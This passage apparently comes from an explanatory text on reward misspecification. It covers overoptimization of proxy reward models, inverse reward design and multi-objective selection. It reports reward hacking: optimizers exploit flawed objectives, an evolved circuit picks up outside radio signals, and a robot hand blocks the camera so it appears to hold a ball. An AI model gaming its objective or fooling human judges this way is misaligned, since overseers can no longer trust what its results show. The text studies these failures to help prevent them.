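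However, judging outcomes does not help people remember everything they want. The rubrics in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues scored whole responses but gave little weight to correctness. Adding up a sensible quantity over a trajectory can also mislead, as when AutoRL's humanoid repeatedly stood up and fell over. Judging outcomes therefore seems to help on tasks with long-term trade-offs, where step rewards are hard to get right, but it may offer no advantage on simple tasks like those in the study by Rani and colleagues.

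The other argument is that picking the best of a few hundred finished policies is less likely to exploit flaws in the objective than training on it directly. Suppose one policy in a million exploits a bug in the simulator. A search that tries 100 unrelated policies will almost certainly miss it, but an agent trained on the objective can learn the exploit gradually if each step towards it raises the score.

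Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared selection with training in an experiment on language models. A "gold" model with 6 billion parameters compared pairs of answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on these comparisons, then used two methods to improve a language model's scores on each proxy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the method keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was to train the language model on the proxy with PPO. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

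To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ it is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 3.6 for 100 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so each tenfold increase in $n$ adds only about 2.3. Under PPO, the divergence grew much faster, roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

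$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$ and then falls. For example, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to about 150 answers.

So far this supports the argument, because selection moves the policy only a short way. But at the same divergence, best-of-$n$ had gained more and gone further past its peak. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, and PPO reached a slightly higher peak. Selection therefore seems safer mainly because it usually raises the proxy less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train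 directly on preference comparisons with no separate reward model, and correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate it.

A reward search also applies more optimization pressure than best-of-$n$ sampling. Each candidate policy has trained for up to millions of steps on a reward that usually resembles the objective, whereas best-of-$n$ draws its candidates at random from one policy. AutoRL, Eureka and DERL also use earlier scores to propose the next rewards. If one of the candidate rewards is the objective itself, as can happen when the objective is forward speed and forward speed is one of the reward terms, the search includes training directly on the objective.

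Selection can find exploits even without reinforcement learning. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which evolutionary search had to produce an oscillating circuit. The winning circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. The argument that lower optimization pressure makes exploits less likely therefore holds for a short search over a few human-chosen weights, but weakens as the search grows.

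### Treating the written reward as evidence

Since a designer cannot list everything in advance, a robot could treat its reward as a clue to what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this idea into a calculation. They assume that a designer tends to pick rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If $\tilde{w}$ is the list of weights the designer wrote down and $w^*$ is the list that expresses what the designer wants, then

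$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory that the robot would follow in the training environment if it optimised $\tilde{w}$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts its features, such as steps on grass. $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$ given the reward the designer wrote.

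Suppose a designer trains a robot on dirt and grass, and the robot later comes across lava. Because there was no lava in training, any weight for lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the designer's reward is no evidence about lava. Suppose also that each step gives a reward of −1, and that the weight for a lava square is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The robot can take a four-step route that crosses one lava square or an eight-step route that avoids lava.

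| Weight for lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

Uncertainty about the reward alone does not make a robot careful, because a robot that maximises the average over plausible rewards takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards, which leads it to take the long route.

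In simulated grids, robots that used this method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also handled a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors agreed during training but one later mistook lava for the target. The robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on. In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers for each square. It still mostly avoided lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly, but did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier.

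The method has several drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The calculation requires solving many planning problems, which is practical on a small grid but not for a humanoid. The method also fails if the true reward is not among the possibilities it considers, and the experiments considered only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the restriction to weighted sums and requires only a set of possible rewards over which a program can do the Bayesian calculation.

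Simulated designers wrote all the rewards in the 2017 experiments, and the model assumes that their errors follow a simple random pattern. Real experts make systematic errors, such as judging states one at a time, and some of their rewards fail even in the environment they were written for. A robot with a high $\beta$ would then rely too heavily on the designer's reward.

The same idea could apply to the objective that guides a search as well as to training rewards, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test this. If an engineer chose "distance" while thinking of flat floors, that choice gives little evidence about what a robot should do on stairs, and the search could be cautious about relying on it there.

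### Separate objectives and human judgement

A simpler remedy is to measure several things separately, without adding them into one score. For a running robot, these might be distance, energy use and number of falls. The search then discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and a person chooses from those that remain. For example, readers would not know that EvoNav's robot got in people's way if the paper had not reported this separately from the robot's success rate.

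The person's work grows quickly with the number of measures. If 100 candidates have unrelated scores, about five remain on average with two measures, and about 28 with four. In practice, good candidates often do well on several measures at once, so fewer remain. Separate measures also miss anything that nobody thought to measure.

People who watch the behaviour may notice problems that the objective misses, as someone did with Eureka's squat-jumping humanoid, and systems such as REvolve use human comparisons to guide the search. People can compare only so many videos, so a common solution is to train a reward model to predict their choices. But this model is another proxy, and optimising it too far causes the fall in true quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

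They found that larger proxy models and more comparisons reduce the problem. Collecting new comparisons during training should also help. The PPO formula predicts that retraining the proxy $k$ times at equal intervals gives a final gain of $\beta d \log k$, assuming the constants stay the same each time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) instead trains several reward models and combines their scores. This helps with errors that differ between the models, but not with mistakes they all learned from the same human judges.

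People can judge only what they see. In one early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. A second camera might have helped, but having more people watch the same video would not have.
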